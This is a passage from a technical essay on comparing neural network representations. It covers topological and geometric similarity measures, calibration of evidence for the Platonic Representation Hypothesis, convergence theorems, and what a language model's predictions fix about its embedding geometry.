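Results on trained networks are mixed. For VGG-11, an image classifier, Barannikov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.976 between RTD and disagreement in predictions, compared with 0.818 for CKA. Klabunde and colleagues tested RTD in the ReSi benchmark by correlating similarity with differences in output between networks that varied only in their random seeds. A positive correlation means that more similar representations went with more similar outputs.

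| Network | RTD | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, which processes graphs | −0.14 | 0.58 |
| BERT, on film reviews | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | −0.18 | 0.30 |

RTD did better on some other tests. It perfectly separated GraphSAGE networks trained on inputs altered by different amounts, while CKA scored 0.75. But overall, the topological measures in the benchmark did worse than those based on alignment, pairwise similarities or neighbours.

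### The order of merging

*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) identifies further problems with RTD. Its scores have no upper limit and depend on the number of inputs, and a few pairs of inputs can dominate them. When Wang and Hu repeated the cluster test, RTD-lite gave the reverse of the expected trend. A symmetric version, which compares the smaller of each pair's two distances with the larger, corrected this. But when they applied the symmetric version to the layers of an image classifier, the first layer could appear closer to the last than a middle layer did.

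They therefore proposed a score based only on the order in which pieces merge. For each layer, they find the shortest set of links that connects all the conditions. They then take every pair linked in either layer and rank these pairs within each layer by the threshold at which they become connected. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, which lies between −1 and 1.

For our rectangles it is −1, the lowest possible score, because the vertical pairs merge first in the wide rectangle and last in the tall one. Like rank-based RSA, the score changes abruptly with the stretch, from 1 at a stretch of 1.9 to −1 at 2.1. Yet all these rectangles have exactly one loop, so two topological summaries can disagree as much as the geometric measures do.

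Wang and Hu report two cases where their score detected something that CKA missed. They trained ten copies of an eight-layer image classifier and compared layers across all 45 pairs of networks. Their score showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, which combines features from across the image, but CKA did not. They also compared 17 language models, including a DeepSeek model made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate a larger model's outputs. CKA between this model and the Qwen2.5 family was low, while one version of their score was high.

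The second result is more impressive because the models' history is known, but it doesn't isolate topology as the cause. Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it distinguished the models best, and they standardised the activations before calculating their score. If they didn't also standardise the activations for CKA, a few neurons with large variance could have lowered the CKA score, since CKA depends heavily on high-variance directions.

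### Loops in networks that add

Topology has a clearer role when the task itself has a loop. Addition modulo 59 wraps round after 58, so 58 + 1 = 0, and we can place the possible answers at equal intervals around a circle. Earlier work claimed that networks learn this task in two ways, depending on their architecture. In the "Clock", the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. In the "Pizza", it represents each number as a point on the circle and adds the two points as vectors, which gives a point inside a disc.

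Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of network do the same thing. They trained 100 copies of each network, with one, two or three layers, and grouped neurons that respond to the same frequency. They then used persistent homology to count the holes in each group's responses to all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

| Architecture | Usual shape in the first layer | Later shape |
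|---|---|---|
| "Clock" and "Pizza" networks, and a simpler network that adds its two inputs | Disc, with no holes | Circle, with one loop, or a disc |
| A network that receives the two inputs side by side | Torus, the surface of a ring doughnut | Circle |

A position on a torus can record both numbers, while a position on a circle can record only their sum. It is therefore natural to interpret the change from a torus to a circle as showing which information the network has merged.

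But persistent homology sometimes indicated a disc at the output, where a circle was expected. In every such case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole. This is a serious failure, because the method is used here to tell circles from discs.

The finding that several networks have discs in their first layer is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any solid cloud of points has no holes. The geometry provides stronger evidence. In the example networks, the disc-shaped responses matched the arrangement that vector addition predicts, and two principal components accounted for more than 99% of their variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also put the torus in the same family as the disc, because a linear projection turns one into the other. Topology alone would count the two shapes as different, so the case for a common algorithm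 also depends on linear structure.

### Topology needs a distance

Topology seems attractive to a realist because it survives smooth distortion. Bending or stretching a continuous loop leaves it a loop, and small movements of sampled points change persistent homology only slightly. If two brains or networks distort the same arrangement differently, they could still share its topology.

But experiments provide only a finite set of points. *The Spaces of Data, Information, and Knowledge* (2014) states the theorem that a topology on a finite set can come from a distance only if it is discrete, meaning that each point is an open set by itself. This is because a ball around any point, with a radius of half the distance to its nearest neighbour, contains no other point. Every finite table of distinct conditions therefore has as many pieces as conditions and no holes, so its topology gives only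 the number of conditions, which is Newman's result again.

Finding a loop therefore requires a distance, and the choice of distance can determine whether we find one. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) placed points around a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each dimension. The noise adds about 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to the squared distance between any two points. Points that were almost touching end up about 2.5 apart, and points on opposite sides of the circle end up about 3.2 apart instead of 2. Persistent homology with Euclidean distance could no longer detect the loop reliably.

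It could do so with effective resistance. Damrich and colleagues calculated this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring how long a random walk along the links takes to get from one point to another and back, with a correction for large graphs. Shortest paths worked less well, probably because a single stray link across the circle creates a shortcut. The same sensitivity let Lin and Kriegeskorte's path lengths detect a crossing in the figure of eight. Damrich and colleagues could tell which distance worked better because they had made the circle and knew the right answer. For a layer of unknown shape, we would need some other reason to trust one distance over another.

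A realist can reply that we use the distance only to discover the topology. If we treat a representation as a function on all possible inputs, its responses may form a continuous shape, which has a topology whether or not we measure distances. This reply is good, but it makes the topology less informative. Suppose the inputs are all images whose pixel values lie between fixed limits, and a layer responds continuously and never gives two images the same activations. By a standard theorem, its responses then have the same topology as the set of images, so every such layer has the same topology, whatever it has learned. Differences can arise only where a layer gives different inputs the same activations, as in modular addition, or where we restrict the inputs.

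### What a linear readout can use

Later layers can also depend on geometry that topology leaves out. As we saw, a linear readout can't tell the wide rectangle's two diagonals apart. Suppose we add a third neuron with an activation of 0.5 for A and D and 0 for B and C. A readout can then separate the diagonals perfectly using that neuron alone.

| Pairs | Distance with two neurons | Distance with three neurons |
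|---|---|---|
| A–C and B–D | 1 | 1.12 |
| A–B and C–D | 2 | 2.06 |
| A–D and B–C | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Because the order of the distances hasn't changed, topological RSA on ranks gives identical tables at every threshold setting, Wang and Hu's score is 1, and the four conditions still form one loop. Linear CKA is 0.998, so it barely reflects the change either. But the centred Gram matrix does contain the difference because, unlike the neighbourhood graph, it determines which divisions of the conditions a linear readout can make.

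Lin and Kriegeskorte point out that in a space of many dimensions, a linear readout can usually divide randomly placed clusters in any way, whatever the exact distances between them. The third neuron makes this possible for the four corners by moving them out of a single plane. If every layer had enough dimensions for its clusters, a realist could ignore much of the large-scale geometry and still know what a linear readout can separate. But the realist would need geometry to tell whether a particular layer has enough dimensions.

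## Do networks converge on distances or on neighbourhoods?

A linear readout needs more than a neighbourhood graph, but a realist might still believe in neighbourhoods and not distances if independently trained networks had only neighbourhoods in common. The analogue of Worrall's argument supports believing in structure that many networks share over structure found in only one. We have seen that large principal components recur when researchers train one architecture from different seeds. A harder test is to compare networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

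### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known claim that networks converge. According to the hypothesis, networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Huh and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks all approach the same statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

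Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions, with each picture and its caption counting as one condition. They measured mutual nearest neighbours with *k* = 10 and reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, but the scores were low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135. This means the two models shared 13.5% of their nearest neighbours on average, compared with 1% by chance.

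To explain why convergence should occur, Huh and colleagues described an idealised learner, as *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts. The learner gives large inner products to observations that tend to occur together. In the ideal case, the inner product for two events *a* and *b* approaches their pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant:

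log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) )

If each event occurs in 10% of scenes and the two occur together in 4%, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.04/(0.1 × 0.1) = 4. These are probabilities of the events, not of the pictures or words that represent them. A vision learner and a language learner would therefore learn the same inner products, provided each event had exactly one picture and one description.

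This explanation predicts more than shared neighbours. Centring removes the constant, so the two learners would have the same centred Gram matrix and a linear CKA of 1. If real networks share only neighbours, the idealised explanation does not describe them well.

### How width and depth raise a score

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two reasons why measured similarity can rise with model size even if larger models are no more alike than smaller ones.

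The first is width. When a random table has many more neurons than inputs, its rows are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so its Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. The same is true of any other random table of that shape, which makes CKA between them high. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated tables with *n* inputs. If both have *p* uncorrelated neurons, it simplifies to

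*p* / (*p* + *n* + 1)

The expected mutual nearest-neighbour score for unrelated tables is *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of width. The table gives both baselines for 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10.

| Neurons in each layer | Linear CKA by chance | Mutual nearest neighbours by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Correlations between neurons in trained networks lower the CKA baseline, but it still grows with width. Gröger and colleagues prove that inflation also occurs when two layers share some structure. In their construction, two layers can have a CKA of 0.25 over all possible inputs, yet their score on a fixed sample approaches 1 as both layers widen. The inflated score correctly describes the sampled inputs, but a claim about convergence concerns the representation as a function on all inputs.

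The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which contains each condition's inner product with itself and is positive in every layer. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. Murphy and colleagues compared the two versions on image classifiers and recordings from people who had looked at the same objects. Ordinary CKA hardly fell when they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled responses. For the correctly ordered ones, it was slightly positive with functional MRI but showed no alignment with recordings of the brain's magnetic field.

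Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 12-layer model and an 80-layer model have 960. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 960 about 3.2. Nearby layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises deeper models' scores.

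### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and recalculating the score. Shuffling preserves all the distances within each model but destroys the correspondence between the models.

We can do this exhaustively for the wide and tall rectangles, because there are only 24 ways to match their corners. Linear CKA is 0.99, 0.89, 0.62, 0.39, 0.22 or 0.10, with each value occurring for four of the matchings. The correct matching gives 0.62, but half of all matchings score at least that much, so this score is no evidence of a relationship between the two layers. With only four conditions, even a strong relationship would be hard to detect.

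With more conditions, one can take a few hundred random shuffles and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the scores exceed. If *s* is the score for the correct pairing, the calibrated score is

(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or zero if *s* is below *τ*. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a larger model scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the larger model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated one. To correct for depth, one applies the same shuffle to every layer, finds the best pair of layers again, and sets the threshold using these best scores.

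### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between the language models' capability and their similarity to vision models. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
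| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They found a similar contrast between CKA and neighbour-based measures when they compared language models with video models. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since two networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours.

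These correlations measure whether agreement grows with capability, not how much agreement there is. Nearly all the model pairs were more similar than chance on the global measures too. A correlation of 0.45 is also well above zero, although the debiased CKA result suggests that little of the global trend is genuine.

Gröger and colleagues also report that the models don't agree on how far apart neighbours are, but the evidence for this is weak. It is that Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1 fell to about zero after calibration. As we have seen, Gaussian CKA can't detect agreement about the distances between neighbours when its bandwidth is much shorter than those distances. Koepke and colleagues found that a picture and its nearest neighbour in the Wikipedia set had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in DINOv2. If activations are scaled to length 1, this corresponds to a squared distance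 of 0.4 and a kernel value of exp(−0.4/0.02), or about two billionths. At a bandwidth of 0.5 the kernel value would be 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues did find agreement after calibration at that bandwidth.

### Neighbours among millions of pictures

A picture's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have other vehicles as its neighbours because the set contains nothing more similar. With millions of pictures to choose from, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original pictures as queries and enlarging the set in which the models looked for neighbours.

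| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Closest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Closest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Larger sets make the test harder, but too little to explain the fall in agreement between vision and language models. When Gröger and colleagues compared two language models or two vision models, agreement at most halved as the set grew to a million, whereas agreement between vision and language on the single closest neighbour fell about fiftyfold. Detailed new captions raised the scores but did not prevent the fall. Agreement remained stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the set, so that the test always covered the closest 1%. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so what they call local agreement is agreement about broad categories.

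Koepke and colleagues then compared vision and language models on a set of labelled photographs with long captions. Linear CKA between the two kinds of model reached 83–92% of its value between two vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%. CKA depends mostly on the directions of greatest variation, and RSA agreement was highest when the researchers kept only the top three of these directions. On this evidence, vision and language models share the coarse layout of the whole set more than its details. This is almost the reverse of "local but not global", but the two results are compatible because this one concerns how much the models agree and the other concerns how agreement grows with capability.

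One of their results, however, may mean that models of different kinds share more fine structure within a category than the collapse in nearest neighbours suggests. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of its value between vision models, a higher proportion than for the whole set.

It is also unclear whether agreement keeps growing with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia set and found that agreement levels off for recent models when capability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this levelling off to poor captions. Across 21 language models, they found that general knowledge correlated with vision-model agreement at 0.46 on the Wikipedia set, but at 0.66 on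 pictures with detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement, so any convergence seems to concern knowledge of what captions describe.

Herbst and colleagues provide useful benchmarks for these scores. With detailed captions, some pairs of separately trained vision and language models shared over 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. CLIP, which was trained from the start to match pictures with captions, scored only 29%. A model can match each picture to its own caption without arranging pictures exactly as it arranges captions. But all these comparisons used 1,024 items, so they again measure coarse neighbourhoods.

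### Agreement up to a rotation

Other work suggests that networks can share much more than neighbours under certain conditions. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* contains a theorem about models trained on positive pairs, which are pairs of observations that a model learns to represent alike. If pictures and text depict the same world, and the pairs in both relate the same states of that world, then separately trained models arrive at the same representation up to a rotation, so all distances would match. Language models that learn by predicting the next word don't train on such pairs, which may be one reason they agree only partly with vision models.

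*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports agreement of this kind in existing models, but for a different set of vectors. Each vector is the direction in a layer's activation space that most increases the model's tendency to produce a particular word. A single rotation mostly aligns these directions between models. When the experimenters rotated a word's vector from a text-only model into a model that also processes images, and added it to one region of an image, the second model named a different object there. The second model had also learned to produce text, so this experiment alone doesn't show agreement between language and vision. It does suggest that networks may share more geometry in how their activations affect the output than in how they respond to inputs.

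### Hard tasks and minimal networks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi prove when convergence must occur. They start from the idea that fewer networks can solve a harder task, so any two that do are more likely to be similar. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, apart from scale.

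In their first theorem, weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, for every neuron used in the task. A ReLU neuron counts as used if the inputs take it across the point where it switches on and the next layer depends on it. The next layer's activations change slope abruptly at that point. A linear map can't remove this kink, so it has to send the switching points of one network's neurons to those of the other's. If no network can solve the task with fewer than 300 used neurons in a layer of 400, at least three quarters of the neurons must match.

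A second theorem extends the agreement backwards from the last layer compared to all earlier ones. It requires stronger assumptions:

- The two networks already agree up to a linear map at that last layer, as they might after learning the same task.
- Each layer is minimal, so that it contains no redundant neurons.
- The weights don't belong to an exceptional set. This set has zero volume, but training could in principle favour it.
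- The neurons use ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of it.

Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether training avoids the exceptional set. Their result for single neurons applies inside the Transformer blocks that have a nonlinear function, but not to the residual stream.

They also prove how several measures are related. If linear CKA is close enough to 1, some rotation and rescaling must align the two layers well. For two layers that each vary equally in 100 directions, their bound implies that at a CKA of 0.99 this alignment leaves at most 20% of the squared variation unexplained. At 0.90 the limit is 63%, and at 0.75 or below the bound guarantees nothing.

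Two layers can match perfectly under a linear map and still have a low CKA. Suppose one layer contains *M* copies of one neuron and a single copy of another, and a second layer contains one copy of the first neuron and *M* of the second. An invertible linear map connects the layers, and the two networks can compute the same function. If the two neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable, linear CKA is 2*M*/(*M*² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies. RSA is also sensitive to such copies. Yamins and Nayebi show that if each distinct neuron is counted once and all neurons are put on a common scale, both CKA and RSA approach 1 as linear alignment improves. They conclude that looking for the right measure is "a bit moot".

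The theorems don't prove that much, so a realist may still need to choose between structures. Strongly aligned ReLU networks can differ in the scale of each neuron. The wide and tall rectangles are strongly aligned, yet their linear CKA is 0.62 and no corner keeps its nearest neighbour. For ReLU networks, the theory therefore supports realism about the neurons themselves, up to order and scale, but doesn't determine distances or neighbourhoods. With softplus, strong alignment fixes the scale as well. The theory concerns networks that solve the same task, and Yamins and Nayebi treat agreement between vision and language as a separate problem that still lacks a comparable proof.

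### From shared to real

Networks may share a structure because they share an architecture, a training method or data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that CKA between language models was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it, and concluded that much of their similarity comes from shared architecture. The comparison doesn't show how much, because the two scores may have different causes. Random weights can preserve some of the similarity between inputs, and training may replace this with a lower similarity that reflects something more informative. Still, the result makes a high score between trained networks weak evidence that they have learned the same facts.

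Shared architecture is a less likely explanation for convergence when one network takes pictures as input and the other takes captions. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and both reflect what people notice and how they classify it. The structure common to vision and language models could therefore be partly a structure of human interests. It could still be real, but a realist who describes it as the structure of the world needs evidence from networks whose data people didn't select or describe.

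Searching only for agreement favours the weakest structure, which is just the number of distinct inputs. So the fact that networks still agree on neighbourhoods after calibration is not by itself a reason to prefer neighbourhoods to distances. A realist should look for the strongest structure on which networks agree more than their shared origins would lead us to expect. For vision and language models, present evidence supports a coarse arrangement of categories, and perhaps a full set of angles for the directions that affect output.

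Convergence is also the wrong test for some claims about a single network. Differences between seeds helped Ding and colleagues predict which language models would fail on misleading sentences, and a search for shared structure would have discarded those differences.

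## What a language model's predictions fix about its geometry

We could ask which structure a single network's predictions depend on, instead of comparing many networks. The invariance group would then contain every transformation that leaves the predictions unchanged. The argument that the next layer's weights can undo a stretch relied on this idea. We can work out its consequences exactly at the last layer of a language model.

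In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) treat this group as a minimum. They argue that if two settings of a network's weights compute the same function but differ in some quantity, that quantity is a property of the weights and not of the function.

### A stretch that changes no probability

A language model's last layer turns the text so far into a context vector λ. The model also stores a token vector γ for each token it could predict next. The probability of token *y* after text *x* is

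*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp(λ(*x*)ᵀγ(*y*)) / Σ exp(λ(*x*)ᵀγ(*y*′))

where the sum runs over all tokens *y*′. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that this formula leaves the geometry open. Take any invertible matrix *A* and any constant vector *b*, and replace every γ by *A*γ + *b* and every λ by (*A*⁻¹)ᵀλ. Each inner product becomes

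λᵀ*A*⁻¹(*A*γ + *b*) = λᵀγ + λᵀ*A*⁻¹*b*

The extra term is the same for every token, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, and no probability changes.

Suppose a model's only tokens are "king", "queen" and their French equivalents "roi" and "reine", with token vectors at the corners of our wide rectangle. Tripling the vertical coordinate of each token vector gives a second model, whose token vectors are at the corners of the tall rectangle. A context vector of (½, 1) in the first model becomes (½, ⅓) in the second.

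| Token | Wide: token vector | Tall: token vector | Inner product in both | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.07 |
| queen | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.20 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 1 | 0.20 |
| reine | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | 2 | 0.53 |

The token closest to "king" is "roi" in the wide rectangle and "queen" in the tall one. We can't tell which is right from the models' predictions, because both models predict the same thing in every context.

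Stretches like this one are possible in real architectures. LLaMA-2, the model that Park and colleagues studied, multiplies each coordinate of the context vector by a learned factor just before taking the inner products. If we divide one factor by three and triple that coordinate in every token vector, we get different weights that compute the same function. Both sets of weights have the same training error, since it depends only on the probabilities, but weight decay or the way training updates the weights may still favour one.

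### When equal predictions imply the same structure

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models make the same predictions and their tokens are varied enough, their representations differ by at most a linear map. Statisticians call this an identifiability result, because the predictions identify the representation up to a known group of transformations.

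The proof uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities:

log( *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *P*(*y*₂ | *x*) ) = λ(*x*)ᵀ(γ(*y*₁) − γ(*y*₂))

In the model with the wide rectangle, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are twice the context vector's first coordinate, and the log-odds of "roi" over "king" equal its second coordinate. In the model with the tall rectangle, these log-odds are twice the first coordinate and three times the second, respectively. Since the log-odds are the same in both models, the same linear map takes every context vector in one model to its counterpart in the other.

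With *p* neurons, we collect *p* token differences as the columns of a matrix *L* for one model and *L*′ for the other. Equal predictions imply *L*′ᵀλ′ = *L*ᵀλ, and therefore

λ′ = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀλ

This step requires both matrices to be invertible, so the *p* differences must be linearly independent, which takes at least *p* + 1 tokens. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. The language model GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than *p* + 1.

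*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models that fail the diversity condition or have different widths. Suppose a layer has three neurons but all the token vectors lie in a horizontal plane. The context vector's third coordinate then never affects a prediction, so another model can distort it in any way, even nonlinearly, and still make the same predictions. Models with the same predictions need to match only on the part of their vectors that contributes to the inner products, and only up to an invertible linear map. That part has the same dimension in all of them.

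The predictions do fix some geometric facts. In both rectangles, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "roi" to "reine". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such steps are parallel, within the part of the space that affects the predictions, exactly when the log-odds between one pair of words are a fixed multiple of the log-odds between the other pair in every context. Shearing a rectangle into a parallelogram keeps these steps parallel but destroys the right angles.

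They also prove that certain linear properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property concerns appending a question, such as "Is the text written in English?", to a text. In some models, the new context vector may be a linear function of the old one, plus a constant, at least as far as the relevant answers are concerned. If this is true of one model, and the property involves only the part of the vectors that affects predictions, then it is true of every model with the same predictions. This is a reason to be a realist about such properties, although it doesn't explain why models have them.

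Roeder and colleagues looked for linear agreement between four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences and SVCCA. The last layers were more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because models of different sizes make different predictions. In a smaller experiment on images, linear agreement increased with the amount of training data and the width of the network.

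### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained models rarely make exactly the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues note that a model may be too narrow to match the true distribution of text, and that the formula gives every text a nonzero probability, even texts that never occur. So we need to know whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly the same structure.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their representations are similar. The KL divergence is the average of log(*P*/*P*′) over inputs and over outputs drawn from the first model, where *P* and *P*′ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to the output. It is zero only when the predictions are equal.

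A classifier with two neurons and four labels illustrates their construction. The label vectors have length ρ and point right, up, left and down. Each input's context vector has length 1 and points the same way as its correct label's vector. A second classifier swaps the vectors of the "up" and "left" labels, along with the context vectors of their inputs.

| Length ρ | Probability of the correct label in both | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
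|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

As ρ grows, the two classifiers' predictions become almost identical, but their context vectors don't change. No linear map connects the two sets of vectors, because the vectors for inputs labelled "right" and "left" point in opposite directions in the first classifier and are perpendicular in the second. In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length increased from 3 to 18, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

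The two classifiers still assign very different relative probabilities to labels that are very unlikely under both. When ρ is 10 and the correct label is "right", the first classifier gives "up" about 22,000 times the probability of "left", and the second gives "left" about 22,000 times the probability of "up". These ratios contain the information about the geometry, but the probabilities are so small that they hardly affect the KL divergence.

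Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, each with only two neurons in the last layer. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one classifier, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The classifiers had almost the same test error but a mean CCA of 0.55. Their predictions were not nearly equal, though, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Such rearrangements may also be more common here than in wide layers, because two neurons leave little room for ten classes.

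We can recover the guarantee by comparing log-probabilities, which give unlikely outputs more influence. To compute Nielsen and colleagues' log-likelihood variance distance, we divide each label's log-probability by how much its log-odds against a reference label vary across inputs. For each label, we then take the standard deviation, across inputs, of the difference between the two models' values. The distance depends on the largest result for any label, and on a similar calculation with labels and inputs exchanged. If this distance is at most ε and the layers have *p* neurons, then the layers' dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*p*ε after allowing for the unknown linear map.

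This bound is very loose for large models. With 4,096 neurons, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. The CIFAR-10 classifiers weren't close enough for it to apply even with two neurons. On an artificial task, however, wider networks made closer predictions and learned more similar representations.

These results weaken the case that predictive success supports all of the linear structure. A realist who follows Worrall in keeping only what successful predictions require may have to give up structure that appears only in the ratios between negligible probabilities.

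### An inner product from independent concepts

The predictions don't determine angles, even when they fix the linear structure completely. Park and colleagues propose using meaning to fix the angles. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because they can't vary independently. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal.

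Context vectors and token vectors transform differently under *A*, so the predictions alone don't determine how to convert a direction among tokens into one among contexts. Park and colleagues prove that, if there are enough separable concepts, a causal inner product converts the token direction that measures a concept into the context direction that changes only that concept.

To estimate the inner product, they assume that knowing the language of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary tells us nothing about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. This leads them to

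⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance used for brain recordings, with variation across the vocabulary in place of noise. When *A* acts on the token vectors, *u* and *v* become *Au* and *Av*, and Σ becomes *A*Σ*A*ᵀ. The inner product doesn't change, because

(*Au*)ᵀ(*A*Σ*A*ᵀ)⁻¹(*Av*) = *u*ᵀ*A*ᵀ(*A*ᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹*A*⁻¹*Av* = *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*

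The horizontal and vertical variances are 1 and ¼ in the wide rectangle and 1 and 9/4 in the tall one. The new inner product turns both rectangles into squares with sides of length 2, as whitening by CCA did.

Orthogonality alone doesn't produce this square. It requires a right angle between gender and language, which both rectangles already have, but doesn't determine the lengths of the sides. In *p* dimensions it leaves *p* numbers free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they pick the values that give the simple formula above.

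The formula also gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight. If we gave each English word nine times the weight of each French one, both rectangles would become 2 by 3.3 instead of 2 by 2, and that result would be just as invariant under *A*. Park and colleagues avoid weighting words by their frequency in real text because separable concepts may be correlated in such text for incidental reasons.

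They tested the inner product on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts such as gender, plurality and language. For 26 of them, the vector differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", pointed in a more consistent direction than differences between random words did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, except for related concepts such as different verb forms. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish passages on Wikipedia, while the gender direction didn't. When they moved the context vector of "Long live the" in the direction computed for gender, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

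Near-orthogonality is weak evidence, as Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025). They took the analysis from a follow-up by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), and applied it to concepts that should not give the same result. Words for joy appeared nearly orthogonal to sadness, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", gave similar results, and so did random, untrained token vectors.

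This is partly because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ spreads the token vectors out in all directions. In a layer with at least as many neurons as tokens, it can make them all exactly orthogonal. In narrower layers, random directions are still nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/√*p* for *p* neurons, or 0.016 for 4,096 neurons.

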